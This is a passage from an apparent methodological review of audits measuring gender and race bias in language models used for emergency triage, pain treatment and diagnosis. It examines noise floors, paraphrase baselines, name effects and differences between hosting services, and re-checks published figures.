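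If the woman's chance of level 3 rises to 0.15, flips against the woman become 13.5% of pairs (0.15 × 0.9) and flips against the man become 8.5% (0.85 × 0.1). The table compares these two models with a third that has no randomness. The third model assigns level 3 to 10 of every 100 men, the women paired with them, and five other women.

| Model | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate | F/M ratio | Net shift |
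|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ignores gender | 9% | 9% | 18% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random, leans against women | 13.5% | 8.5% | 22% | 1.6 | 5 points |
| Not random, same lean | 5% | 0% | 5% | no upper limit | 5 points |

The second model puts as many women at level 3 as the third does, and as many men. Randomness raises the flip rate from 5% to 22% and lowers the ratio towards 1, but the expected net shift is exactly 5 points for both models. When there are only two levels, the expected net shift is the woman's chance of level 3 minus the man's, so randomness doesn't affect it unless it changes those chances. With three or more levels, this rule is only approximate.

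It is tempting to subtract the floor of 18% from the 22% and call the remaining 4 points the effect of gender. But the woman's text now has a noise floor of its own, 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 25.5%. The average of the two floors is 21.75%, only a quarter of a point below the flip rate. Writing q for the chance of level 3:

$$\text{flip rate} - \text{average noise floor} = (q_{\text{woman}} - q_{\text{man}})^2$$

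A model can be biased even if its flip rate is no higher than the noise floor. If it rates one woman in twenty a level less urgent because of her sex, and this bias is spread evenly over the patients, the flip rate rises above the noise floor by only 0.25 percentage points (5% squared). An audit would need more than 400,000 pairs to detect that excess reliably, but only about 700 to detect the uneven split between F and M.

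Some auditors reduce noise by running each text several times and keeping the most common answer. With three runs, the 18% in the first row falls to 5.4%. The net shift in the second row also falls, from 5 points to 3.3, because a majority vote hides small differences in probability. Averaging the runs instead would keep the full 5 points.

### Estimating the noise floor in *EQUITRIAGE*

Young and Matthews measured the floor for one model by submitting 500 vignettes to Gemini twice at temperature 0. In 2 of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%, 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%), the answer was level 3 in one run and level 4 in the other. The test used a different online service from the one that produced Gemini's main results, and that difference can affect the answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only the serving software shifted benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

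Young and Matthews are careful about this in their results, but in their discussion they say the test confirms that "all observed effects reflect input differences rather than inference noise". A repeat test on Gemini can't establish that for the other four models.

Young and Matthews designed their blinded prompt to remedy bias, but it also works as a repeat test, which gives a rough estimate of noise for all five models. Blinding deletes the line with the patient's name, age and gender, and changes any remaining pronouns to "they". Keisha's and DeShawn's descriptions then both begin with the complaint, "Abd pain, Tachypnea", and are identical. If blinding works as described, every flip under it is a disagreement between two answers to the same text. Young and Matthews compare Gemini's blinded flip rate with noise in this way, but they discuss the other models' blinded rates only as a measure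 of how well blinding worked. Reading the table below as a set of noise floors is therefore an inference.

| Model | Flip rate with gender shown (95% interval) | Flip rate when blinded (95% interval) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% (11.1–12.4) | 0.5% (0.4–0.7) | +11.2 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% (9.3–10.5) | 4.8% (4.4–5.2) | +5.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% (11.4–12.7) | 11.9% (11.2–12.5) | +0.1 points |
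| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% (12.1–13.4) | 13.5% (12.8–14.2) | −0.8 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% (42.8–44.8) | 63.5% (62.5–64.4) | −19.7 points |

The F/M ratios support this reading. Flips between identical texts should split evenly, giving a ratio of 1, and under blinding all five intervals for the ratio include 1.

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano flip clearly more often when the text shows gender. Noise would account for about 47 of Gemini's 1,098 flips and roughly half of GPT-4.1-Nano's. When the two texts are identical, DeepSeek and Mistral flip about as often, and Nemotron flips more often. Even with no gender in the text, all three exceed the 5% threshold that Young and Matthews set for random variation. Young and Matthews' finding that all five models are sensitive to gender depends on that threshold, and the flip rates of these three don't support the finding.

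DeepSeek is still sensitive to gender. Its blinded flips were split evenly, with about 556 against the woman and 556 against the man, while its baseline flips were split about 766 to 356. The total hardly changed because a small increase in the woman's chance of a given answer and a small decrease in the man's can shift the ratio without much effect on the flip rate. In the invented example, if the woman's chance of level 3 were 12.5% and the man's 7.5%, the model would flip 18.1% of pairs, compared with 18% if both chances were 10%, but the ratio would be 1.8. The evidence of DeepSeek's sensitivity to gender is therefore its baseline ratio of 2.15, which noise can only have pulled towards 1.

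Mistral shows no clear response to gender on either measure. Its ratio is 0.92 with gender and 0.93 without.

Rounding error is unlikely to explain Nemotron's 63.5% flip rate, which is close to the 66.7% expected from a model picking at random from three equally likely levels. Perhaps the service didn't apply the temperature setting, or some difference remained between the two texts. Long answers may also have contributed. The average answer across all models and prompts was about 430 tokens, so a small difference could grow considerably before the model gave the level, if the level comes at the end. Sending Nemotron the same vignettes twice would help narrow down the cause, but nobody has reported doing so.

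Blinding is an imperfect control even if the texts match exactly, because it removes information that a model uses. Age matters in triage, and a model that isn't given the patient's age may alternate between two levels. The squared term in the formula above can't be negative, and a similar result holds for any number of levels, so a flip rate should not fall below the average noise floor of the two texts. Nemotron's flip rate was 43.8%, so its floor on the full text must be about that or less, well under its blinded floor of 63.5%. For GPT-4.1-Nano, the error could go the other way. If its answers vary more on the full text than on the blinded one, 4.8% is too low a floor and the gap of 5.1 points is too wide. Gemini's result is the safest, because its repeat test on the full text also gave a very low figure.

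A proper repeat test would have taken little compute. Submitting 1,000 of the full vignettes twice to each model would be enough to estimate a floor of 12% to within about 2 percentage points.

### Is a gender swap worse than any other small edit?

Gemini's flips are mostly real responses to the text, but a swap changes more than the patient's gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that every swap is a "compound treatment". Replacing "female" with "male" also introduces a token that has a different frequency in the model's training data and appears there alongside different words. An auditor could instead change a pronoun or a name, and each wording might move the answer by a different amount, in which case "the effect of gender" has no single value. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the effect of losing weight, which may depend on whether the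 patient dieted or had surgery.

To address this, they compare the swap with a harmless rewording of the same size. They measure the share of tokens that the gender swap changes in a vignette, then ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share. The program measures each attempt and repeats the request, up to 50 times, until the paraphrase is within half a percentage point of the target. For the gender edits in their main experiment, 196 of 200 paraphrases came that close. The flip rate after this rewording is the paraphrase baseline.

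A fair comparison between a gender swap and a paraphrase requires edits of similar size, because larger edits can flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, a small Llama model's flip rate on whether the patient could manage at home rose from 6% to 14%. A gender swap that changes one word would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half the text.

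The first test of the method used 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Questions in which gender matters clinically had been removed. The two models tested were smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

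For the smaller model, the gender swap changed about 137 answers (14.9%) and the paraphrase changed about 130. Without the paraphrase result, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias. For the larger model, the swap changed about 13 more answers than the paraphrase did. The paper's abstract gives only the smaller model's result, so someone who reads only the abstract could think that neither model showed a gender effect.

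### A second look at MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues then reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset*, in which Gourabathina and colleagues had reported that models were more sensitive than clinicians to changes of gender and style. The clinicians were 36 medical students. They and four models answered the same three yes-or-no questions about home care, visits and tests as in *Sense and Sensitivity*. The models answered three times at temperature 0.7, but the study had no paraphrase baseline and did not compare its results with repeated runs of the same text.

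The original finding relies on mutual information, a measure of how much the answer to one version reveals about the answer to the other. Gourabathina and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of stability. They chose the measure because the models recommended home care for almost nobody and tests for almost everybody. But mutual information is always low when nearly all the answers are the same. A student who says yes to half of the cases and changes a fifth of the answers at random after the swap would score about 0.19. A model that says yes to 99 cases in 100 and never changes an answer would score only 0.06, so it would look less stable than the student. This example follows from the formula and comes from neither group, but Yang and colleagues do show in simulations that the measure can detect nothing when answers are that lopsided. The original comparison between models and clinicians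 is therefore weak evidence, whichever baseline is right.

The reanalysis used 100 vignettes and tested four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. With two Llama models, the three questions and five measures of change, that made 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline. After correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. None of the 60 tests on gender was significant. The effects of gender edits also did not exceed a cruder baseline, in which the researchers added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the start of the text.

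Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with the noise floor by drawing ten answers to every text at temperature 0.7. For the larger Llama model, the gender swap exceeded the noise on two of the three questions. Of the 14 combinations of edit, question and model that exceeded the noise, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. The larger model's answers appear to change with the patient's gender, but not detectably more than with any other small edit. They caution that the two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may explain only part of the drop from 14 to 2.

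Because the method found so little, the researchers checked that it could detect an effect. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger in 96%, far above the baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older, and the answers barely changed. These checks rule out a broken method, but they don't show that it can detect effects much smaller than 87%. By a rough calculation, with only 100 vignettes and a strict threshold, the flip-rate test could reliably detect only an excess of about 15 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of Gemini's 11.2 points.

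### Measuring probabilities instead of flips

For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities behind the answers. Their preferred measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. Here P and Q are the model's probabilities for the two versions, k runs over the possible answers, and M is the midpoint between P and Q:

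$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}, \qquad M_k = \frac{P_k+Q_k}{2}$$

In the earlier example, the pair with probabilities of 90% and 55% for level 2 did not flip but has a JSD of 0.12, while the pair with 51% and 49% flipped with a JSD of only 0.0003. In simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

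JSD requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't release, and the probability of the next token is a poor guide to an answer that comes after a page of reasoning. JSD also doesn't measure the direction of a change, and neither do the other four measures in the reanalysis. Suppose a paraphrase shifts a model's probabilities towards more urgency for some patients and less for others, while describing the patient as a woman shifts them by the same amount but always towards less urgency. JSD would be equal for both edits, but only the second puts women at a disadvantage. DeepSeek's results in *EQUITRIAGE* look much like this.

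Yang and colleagues test whether gender swaps shift answers in a consistent direction, using a regression that codes a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. They applied it to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking the model Qwen3-32B to name each person's profession. Gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, but a swap to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6, a highly statistically significant effect. The model usually assigned such a high probability to one profession that this shift rarely changed its answer. Yang and colleagues report no such regression for gender in the medical data, so their results there do not rule out a consistent bias against women or men.

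The paraphrases are another weak point, because even a small rewording can alter a medical description. In one of the paper's examples, a woman feels a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms when she sneezes, and the matched paraphrase calls it "fairly intense". That is arguably a little worse, and a triage model should respond to the severity of pain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that it makes their test conservative, because if some paraphrases change the medical content, the baseline is too high and a real gender effect is harder to detect. They therefore interpret a null result as a failure to distinguish the effect of gender from that of rewording, which is a weaker claim than finding no effect.

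### What a total of changed answers needs beside it

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report a total with no such baseline. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions, both as written and with each of six openings that described the patient as male or female and as White, Black or Hispanic. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%).

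The medical models ran at temperature 0.7, so some of those answers would have changed even with the same opening. Purkayastha and colleagues ran each question ten times, so they could calculate the noise floor from the 45 possible pairs of runs, but they don't report it. Their table of results by model is also puzzling. Its change rates average 36%, although every model answered the same number of questions. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so the table may count questions instead of comparisons.

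A noise floor alone would not be enough to attribute changed answers to race or sex, because the openings also add words and sometimes an age. When the program didn't detect an age at the start of a question, it made the patient 45. One case therefore begins "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and the answer to it changed. The presence of two patients could explain the change as easily as race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues recognise this and call the exercise a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex. Testing a neutral opening, such as "A 45-year-old patient presents with", would show how many answers change because of the extra words and the invented age.

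The saved answers already contain a better comparison for gender. Pairing each male opening with the female opening for the same race would give 2,700 matched pairs with the same age and, apart from gender, the same added words. The ten repeat runs could provide only an approximate noise floor for those pairs, because they used the questions without an opening.

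## Is it the gender word, the name or something else that moves the answer?

The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* changes Keisha to DeShawn and "female" to "male" at once. If the answer changes, the cause could be the gender word, the name or the two together. The cause matters because a hospital can delete names before a model reads the text without losing clinical information, but it can't delete the patient's sex as freely, since sex sometimes affects the right answer.

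Young and Matthews therefore ran separate tests on the two models whose answers tended to disfavor women. In the gender-only test, Keisha keeps her name but is described as a "59-year-old male". In the name-only test, she stays female but is renamed Aaliyah, another name from the pool for Black women. Each test covered all 9,346 patients and compared each new answer with the model's answer to the original vignette.

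| Model | What changes | Flip rate | F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gender word only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Name only | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Both | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gender word only | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Both | 11.7% | 1.34 |

Young and Matthews conclude that DeepSeek and Gemini show the same lean against women through different mechanisms. In DeepSeek, changing the gender word alone produces a lean. In Gemini, changing only the gender word or only the name does not, so they argue that the lean appears only when the model reads a name and a gender that match. The evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek than for Gemini.

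### DeepSeek: the word, and probably the name too

In the gender-only test, DeepSeek's answer flips against the woman about 628 times and against the man 400 times, a net shift of 2.4% against the woman. The full swap produces a net shift of 4.4%, so the gender word alone accounts for a little over half of the full shift.

Young and Matthews describe DeepSeek's response to names as symmetric because the name-only ratio is 1.02. But that test only swaps names of the same gender, such as Keisha and Aaliyah, so it can't show what happens when a woman's name becomes a man's. The remaining 2 points of net shift appear between "Keisha, male" and "DeShawn, male", where only the name differs. So the gender carried by the name probably adds to the lean, though Young and Matthews don't draw this conclusion. The study has no "DeShawn, 59-year-old female" version, which would show the effect of the name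 while the gender word stays the same.

The name-only test also gives a better idea of DeepSeek's noise than the 11.9% flip rate under blinding. A flip rate should not fall below the average noise floor of the two texts, and the name-only flip rate was 9.9%, so DeepSeek's floor on the full vignettes can hardly be higher than that. On this estimate, the full swap flips at least 2 percentage points more pairs than noise would.

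### The trouble with "Keisha, male"

Changing the gender word but keeping the name creates a mismatch. A model might interpret "Keisha, 59-year-old male" as a typing error, a transgender patient or a man with an unusual name. The name still suggests a woman, so the test may understate the gender word's own effect.

The model may also react to the mismatch itself. Suppose it rates any patient whose name doesn't match the stated gender as less urgent. Because the mismatched version has the opposite gender to the original, the flip counts against men when the original patient is a woman and against women when the original is a man. With similar numbers of each, the mismatch raises the flip rate and pulls the ratio towards 1. Gemini's gender-only result, with 19.2% flips and a ratio of 1.00, fits this pattern.

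An auditor can avoid the mismatch by using names that suit either gender. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of hiring, took the 25 most gender-neutral names in US Census data and added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)". A separate experiment used common male and female names to convey gender. The two experiments test pronouns and names separately, and neither pairs a name with conflicting pronouns.

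The answer can depend on which cue signals gender. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026), women accounted for 93.1% of the gendered responses about one type of ADHD when the cue was explicit and 60.7% when it was implicit. The second figure is close to the 61.3% in the clinical comparison data. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, explicit labels and earlier conversations as cues to a user's gender, testing three models on health, salary and legal questions. In eight of the nine model-topic combinations, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which gender the model favoured. A result for the gender word therefore can't be assumed to hold for names, or vice versa.

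### Gemini's answers came from two hosting services

A mismatch between name and gender can't explain Gemini's name-only result. "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female" is as natural as "Keisha, 59-year-old female", yet changing only the name flipped 18.5% of answers, while changing the name and gender together flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that fits the gender stabilises the model's answers, but the names in the name-only test fit too. It would be strange if replacing Keisha with Aaliyah affected Gemini's answers more than replacing her with a man called DeShawn.

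A simpler explanation is that the hosting service changed. Young and Matthews got Gemini's original and full-swap answers through Ollama Cloud. They ran the separate tests through OpenRouter and compared those answers with the Ollama Cloud originals. Gemini's answers flipped between 18% and 19% of the time in every condition run this way, including a third that removed the name and gender but kept the age. DeepSeek's answers all came from one service, and its flip rates show no such surplus. The change of service may therefore account for most of Gemini's flips in the separate tests, though this is an inference. Young and Matthews disclose the change and list it as a limitation, but they expect any differences to be minor and base their explanation of Gemini's flips on the comparison.

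Their repeat test doesn't rule it out. Gemini's answers differed in only 0.4% of repeated cases on OpenRouter and 0.5% of blinded pairs on Ollama Cloud, but two services can each be this consistent and still give different answers from each other. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found this when they ran the same models at temperature 0 with different serving software. For one small DeepSeek model, each program's score on 1,319 maths questions was the same in all twelve runs, yet the answers from Ollama's software differed from those of the reference software on 27.4% of the questions.

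In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews had the same problem with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They ran a compressed copy on their own computer and a less compressed one through an online provider. Pain ratings barely differed, but the online copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. Compression, software, provider and prompt format all differed, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause. For this audit, they fixed each online model to a single provider and disabled automatic switching.

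Gemini differs from these examples because Google has not released its weights. Both services presumably pass requests on to Google, so their settings are more likely to differ than their software. One setting that may differ is how much the model reasons before it answers. According to Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3*, Gemini 3 Flash reasons by default, though developers can limit this. Google gives "high" as the default effort for the preview version that *EQUITRIAGE* used. Young and Matthews class Gemini as a non-reasoning model and report no setting for reasoning effort. Gemini's answers could easily have shifted if the two services passed on different levels of effort, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

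Answers may also change over time, since a provider can change a model without renaming it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of investment decisions a year later using the same model identifier. The model's preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The requests in *EQUITRIAGE* spanned only about 14 days, so such a change is less likely there.

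### What a ratio of 0.82 can mean when nobody's gender changes

In the name-only test, Keisha is swapped for Aaliyah, so both versions of the patient are women and the F/M ratio has no male version to compare. Young and Matthews acknowledge that the ratio here reflects an asymmetry between names of the same gender and doesn't measure bias between women and men. They don't explain the calculation, but they probably kept the formula from the main audit, which treats the new version as the other gender. If Aaliyah were rated less urgent than Keisha, that formula would count the flip as one against a man.

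On that assumption, the ratio should be close to 1, because the old and new names come from the same pool and neither should do worse on average. DeepSeek's ratio of 1.02 is consistent with this. Gemini's ratio is 0.82, with a confidence interval that excludes 1, so the names alone are unlikely to explain it.

A change of service between the original and swapped versions could have produced the ratio of 0.82. Suppose the originals ran on Ollama Cloud, the swapped versions ran on OpenRouter, and Gemini rates patients as less urgent on OpenRouter. Each resulting flip then counts against the man if the original patient is a woman, and against the woman if the original patient is a man. Women make up 53.8% of the hospital records behind the audit. If the sample has the same mix and every flip goes in this direction, the ratio of flips against women to flips against men is 46.2/53.8, or 0.86,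 which is within sampling error of 0.82. This explanation works only if nearly all the flips go the same way, or if answers for female patients flip more often than answers for male patients.

The same shift would distort the gender-only test. Gemini's name-only flips split about 780 to 951, a difference of 171 towards the men's side. If the change of service pushed the gender-only flips by the same amount, they would have leaned against women by about 171 without it, instead of splitting evenly. That is close to the lean of 160 in the full swap, which ran entirely on Ollama Cloud. Gemini's bias would then come mainly from the gender word, as much of DeepSeek's does, and the two models' mechanisms might not differ much. This estimate rests on several assumptions and does not replace a proper test.

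Young and Matthews could settle the matter by sending the 9,346 original vignettes and the fully swapped versions to OpenRouter, then comparing all the conditions within that service. If the gender-only and name-only flip rates stayed near 19% and the lean still appeared only in the full swap, their reading of Gemini would hold.

They could learn a good deal from answers they already have. Both services have answered the 500 vignettes in the repeat test. If the service causes the surplus, the two should differ on roughly 90 vignettes, and if it has no effect, on only a handful. They could also compare the gender-only answers with the name-only answers, since both sets came from OpenRouter. For every patient, this would compare "Keisha, male" with "Aaliyah, female". A ratio well above 1 would mean that the gender word produces a lean in Gemini.

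### How many names an audit needs

A name's own effect can pass for an effect of gender, and adding more patients doesn't help. Suppose a model's answers vary from one woman's name to another with a standard deviation of s, and vary as much between men's names. With K names for each gender, the choice of names adds an error to the measured gap between women and men, with a typical size of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}}$$

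If s is 4 percentage points, the error is about 5.7 points with one name per gender, 4.0 with two, 2.5 with five and 1.3 with twenty. The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula. *EQUITRIAGE* has 80 names per gender, so its error would be about 0.6 points overall.

In the pain audit, one name may have skewed the result. Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, for whom Young and Matthews had used two names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on the ten-point scale, but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, the result would have looked like a difference between groups. Young and Matthews present this explanation as a hypothesis, and each name had only 30 responses, spread over six cases. Two names are also too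 few to estimate how much ratings vary between names in general.

With more names, the auditor can drop each in turn and check whether the result holds. *AgentFairBench* (2026) does this with five names for each combination of race and gender, and uses the same surnames for women and men so that only the first name conveys gender. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also uses five names per combination, 40 in all, to audit decisions on hiring, lending and triage. Dropping any one name changed its main results by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so an individual name doesn't always matter much.

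They also found that the way an auditor assigns names to cases can create a false effect. In one part of their study, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker than those with White names, which produced an apparent racial gap of 0.42 points on a five-point scale. The gap almost disappeared when every application had the same mix of names. Matched pairs prevent this error when an auditor compares women with men, because each patient appears as both, but it can still affect a comparison of Keisha with Aaliyah unless both names appear on the same patients.

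*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of hiring, compares the effect of switching to a name from another group with a baseline, the effect of switching to a different name from the same group. It matches the names by how often they occur in a large collection of training text. A clinical audit could do the same by leaving out the gender word and comparing a change from Keisha to DeShawn with a change from Keisha to Aaliyah. If the first change had a larger effect, the excess would come from the gender that the name conveys, provided that both sets of answers came from the same service.

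## What have recent audits found, and why do they disagree?

Auditors using similar methods have found models that rate women as less urgent than men, models that rate them as more urgent, and models with no detectable difference. Young and Matthews reported the most thorough null result in their audit of pain treatment, published in November 2026, six months after *EQUITRIAGE*.

### Pain treatment: no detectable difference

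Research on doctors gave some reason to expect a difference. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain in which women and men had similar pain scores, but 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. But they made no prediction about sex, because the evidence on human clinicians is less consistent for sex than for race.

The researchers presented each case as eight patients, a woman and a man from each of four racial groups. One set of prompts stated race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and another used a name, such as Emily Walsh or Jamal Washington. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same case.

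The first part used six cases to test four open models small enough to run on a single workstation: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B, Ministral-3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B. The second part tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing one model with one reasoning setting. The additional models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a larger Qwen3 and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. Seventeen of the configurations also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. The audit analysed 58,080 responses, and the online models cost $14.68 to run.

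An audit can miss bias if models copy their answers from the case. In a pilot by Young and Matthews, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When asked for their own assessment, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 repeated that number every time, Gemma did so in 83% of responses and Ministral in 61%. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

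The models ran at temperature 0.7, so their answers varied at random. The software's random choices depend on a starting number called the seed, and Young and Matthews used the same seed for both patients in a comparison so that the same random choices applied to both. Ministral's pain rating changed in 35.4% of repeats of an identical prompt with a new seed, but in only 5.2% of comparisons between different patients with the same seed. The second figure is lower because sharing a seed removed most of the random variation. When the patients had different seeds, the ratings differed in 34.5% of comparisons, about the same as the rate for repeats of an identical prompt.

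Sharing a random seed between runs had little effect on models that reasoned at length, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam could not use one. Across the Q-Pain results, changing the patient altered the answer slightly more often than repeating the same prompt did. The median difference was 0.5 percentage points, and the largest was 4.2.

None of the 1,386 corrected comparisons was significant, but the audit may simply have been too small to detect a difference, so Young and Matthews also tested for equivalence. The researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter, and two groups count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference fits inside it. The table gives the Q-Pain results, with 238 comparisons for each outcome.

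| Outcome | Smallest detectable difference, least precise configuration | Equivalent within a wide margin | Equivalent within a narrow margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating, 0 to 10 | 0.18 points | 238 (±0.5 points) | 237 (±0.25 points) |
| Opioid offered | 8.7 percentage points | 229 (±10 percentage points) | 170 (±5 percentage points) |
| High dose recommended | 10.6 percentage points | 222 (±10 percentage points) | 118 (±5 percentage points) |

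The pain ratings were practically the same for every patient. The evidence on opioids is weaker, and a difference of 5 percentage points could have gone unnoticed in many comparisons.

Of the seven patients compared with the White man, only the White woman differs from him in sex alone, so Young and Matthews also averaged the difference between women and men over the four racial groups. For pain ratings, this difference had no consistent direction across models. Six comparisons within individual configurations were significant after a less strict correction. All six favoured a Black patient over the White man, but three involved women and three involved men, so they show no sign of a sex effect either.

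The audit would probably have detected an 11-point gap in opioid prescribing, like the one among the emergency patients. But the Q-Pain cases were easy. Their author considered a low dose of an opioid the right answer in all 50, and nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to the White man in at least 95% of responses. Bias is more likely to affect a decision that could go either way, and the audit had few such decisions. The models differed far more from one another, with the White man getting the high dose in 6% of Gemma's responses and 93% of Llama 3.2's.

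Young and Matthews cite an earlier null result by Cameron Young and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases in every combination of race and sex. Neither race nor sex affected the models' pain ratings or choice of opioid.

### Triage: opposite results from the same hospital

In *EQUITRIAGE*, DeepSeek and Gemini both rated the woman in a pair less urgent more often than the man. The difference was largest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, an F/M ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83.

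Chest pain makes up roughly an eighth of the sample, or about 1,170 pairs. DeepSeek flipped on around 9% of these, below its overall rate of 12.0%. Of these flips, 91 went against the woman and ten against the man. Random flips should split about evenly between the two, so even if all ten against the man were random, only about ten of the 91 against the woman would be. Most of DeepSeek's flips in chest pain therefore look like real responses to the swap, which is not true of its flips as a whole.

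The size of the ratio is uncertain because only ten flips went against the man. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 17.5. The direction is much clearer, with a sign test statistic of 65. Young and Matthews don't give Gemini's counts, but the smallest whole numbers with a ratio of 4.83 are 29 and 6. Even those counts would give a statistic of 15.1, above the threshold of 12.2 that corrects for the audit's 105 subgroup ratios.

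The models may have learned that women with chest pain are, on average, less likely to be having a heart attack. But Lee and colleagues point out that the ESI guidelines have no explicit rules for adjusting the level by sex, so the scale does not justify a lower priority for the woman.

Chest pain explains only part of DeepSeek's lean. Without it, the flips would still split about 675 to 346, a ratio of nearly 2. The ratio was 3.88 for neurological complaints and 2.41 for abdominal pain. Young and Matthews had predicted that psychiatric complaints would be among the worst, but the ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini. If the models flipped psychiatric pairs about as often as other pairs, neither ratio would be significant after correction.

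Gemini's ratio rises with the patient's age, from 0.91 for ages 18–44 to 1.66 for ages 45–64 and 2.13 for ages 65 and over. By the formula for net shift, this is a change from 0.6% against men in the youngest group to 3.9% against women in the oldest. Young and Matthews contrast this with heart attack deaths, where the gap between women and men is widest among the young. They suggest that models may more readily attribute symptoms to harmless causes in older women. Older patients may also have had chest pain more often, and Gemini's lean was strongest for that complaint. Separate age results for each complaint would help distinguish these explanations.

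Young and Matthews say in their discussion that DeepSeek's lean also increases with age, but the lean is strongest in middle age, with a ratio of 2.90, and about the same in the youngest and oldest groups, at 1.87 and 1.97.

The differences by race are less convincing. DeepSeek's ratio was highest for Hispanic patients (2.79) and lowest for Black patients (1.92). If the sample has the hospital's racial mix, the ratio for Hispanic patients comes from about 106 flips, split roughly 78 to 28, and the gap between it and the ratio for White patients (2.14) could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.26). DeepSeek's ratio was at least 1.9 in every racial group, so its lean against women does not depend on any one group.

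Lee and colleagues also used the ESI, with patients from a public sample of the same Boston database, but found a difference in the opposite direction. Three of their seven models rated women as more urgent, by an average of 0.11 of a level for GPT-4o-mini, 0.16 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.27 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex. They ran all the models at temperature 0 and reported no repeat test.

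Lee and colleagues highlight GPT-4o-mini's average level of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women, compared with 3.05 for White men. These two groups differ in both sex and race. The gap was 0.29 between White women and White men, and zero between Black women and Black men. They also say that White men were the lowest priority in all seven models, but their table shows this for only three, including Claude 3 Sonnet, where White men tied with Asian men.

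Some averages in the table may also include fewer patients than reported. Lee and colleagues describe 190 patients, so every average should be a whole number divided by 190. GPT-4o-mini's average for Hispanic men is 2.846, but the nearest possible averages are 2.842 (540/190) and 2.847 (541/190). All of this model's averages fit 65 patients instead. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's averages fit 44 patients, Claude 3 Haiku's fit 60 and Claude 3 Sonnet's fit 42, while the other three models' averages fit 190.

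If this inference is right, each of the three significant results for sex comes from at most about a third of the patients. Lee and colleagues mention no exclusions that would explain this. If the missing patients' levels never changed, Claude 3 Sonnet's gap over all 190 patients would be about 0.06 of a level instead of 0.27.

### Diagnosis: differences that are hard to call bias

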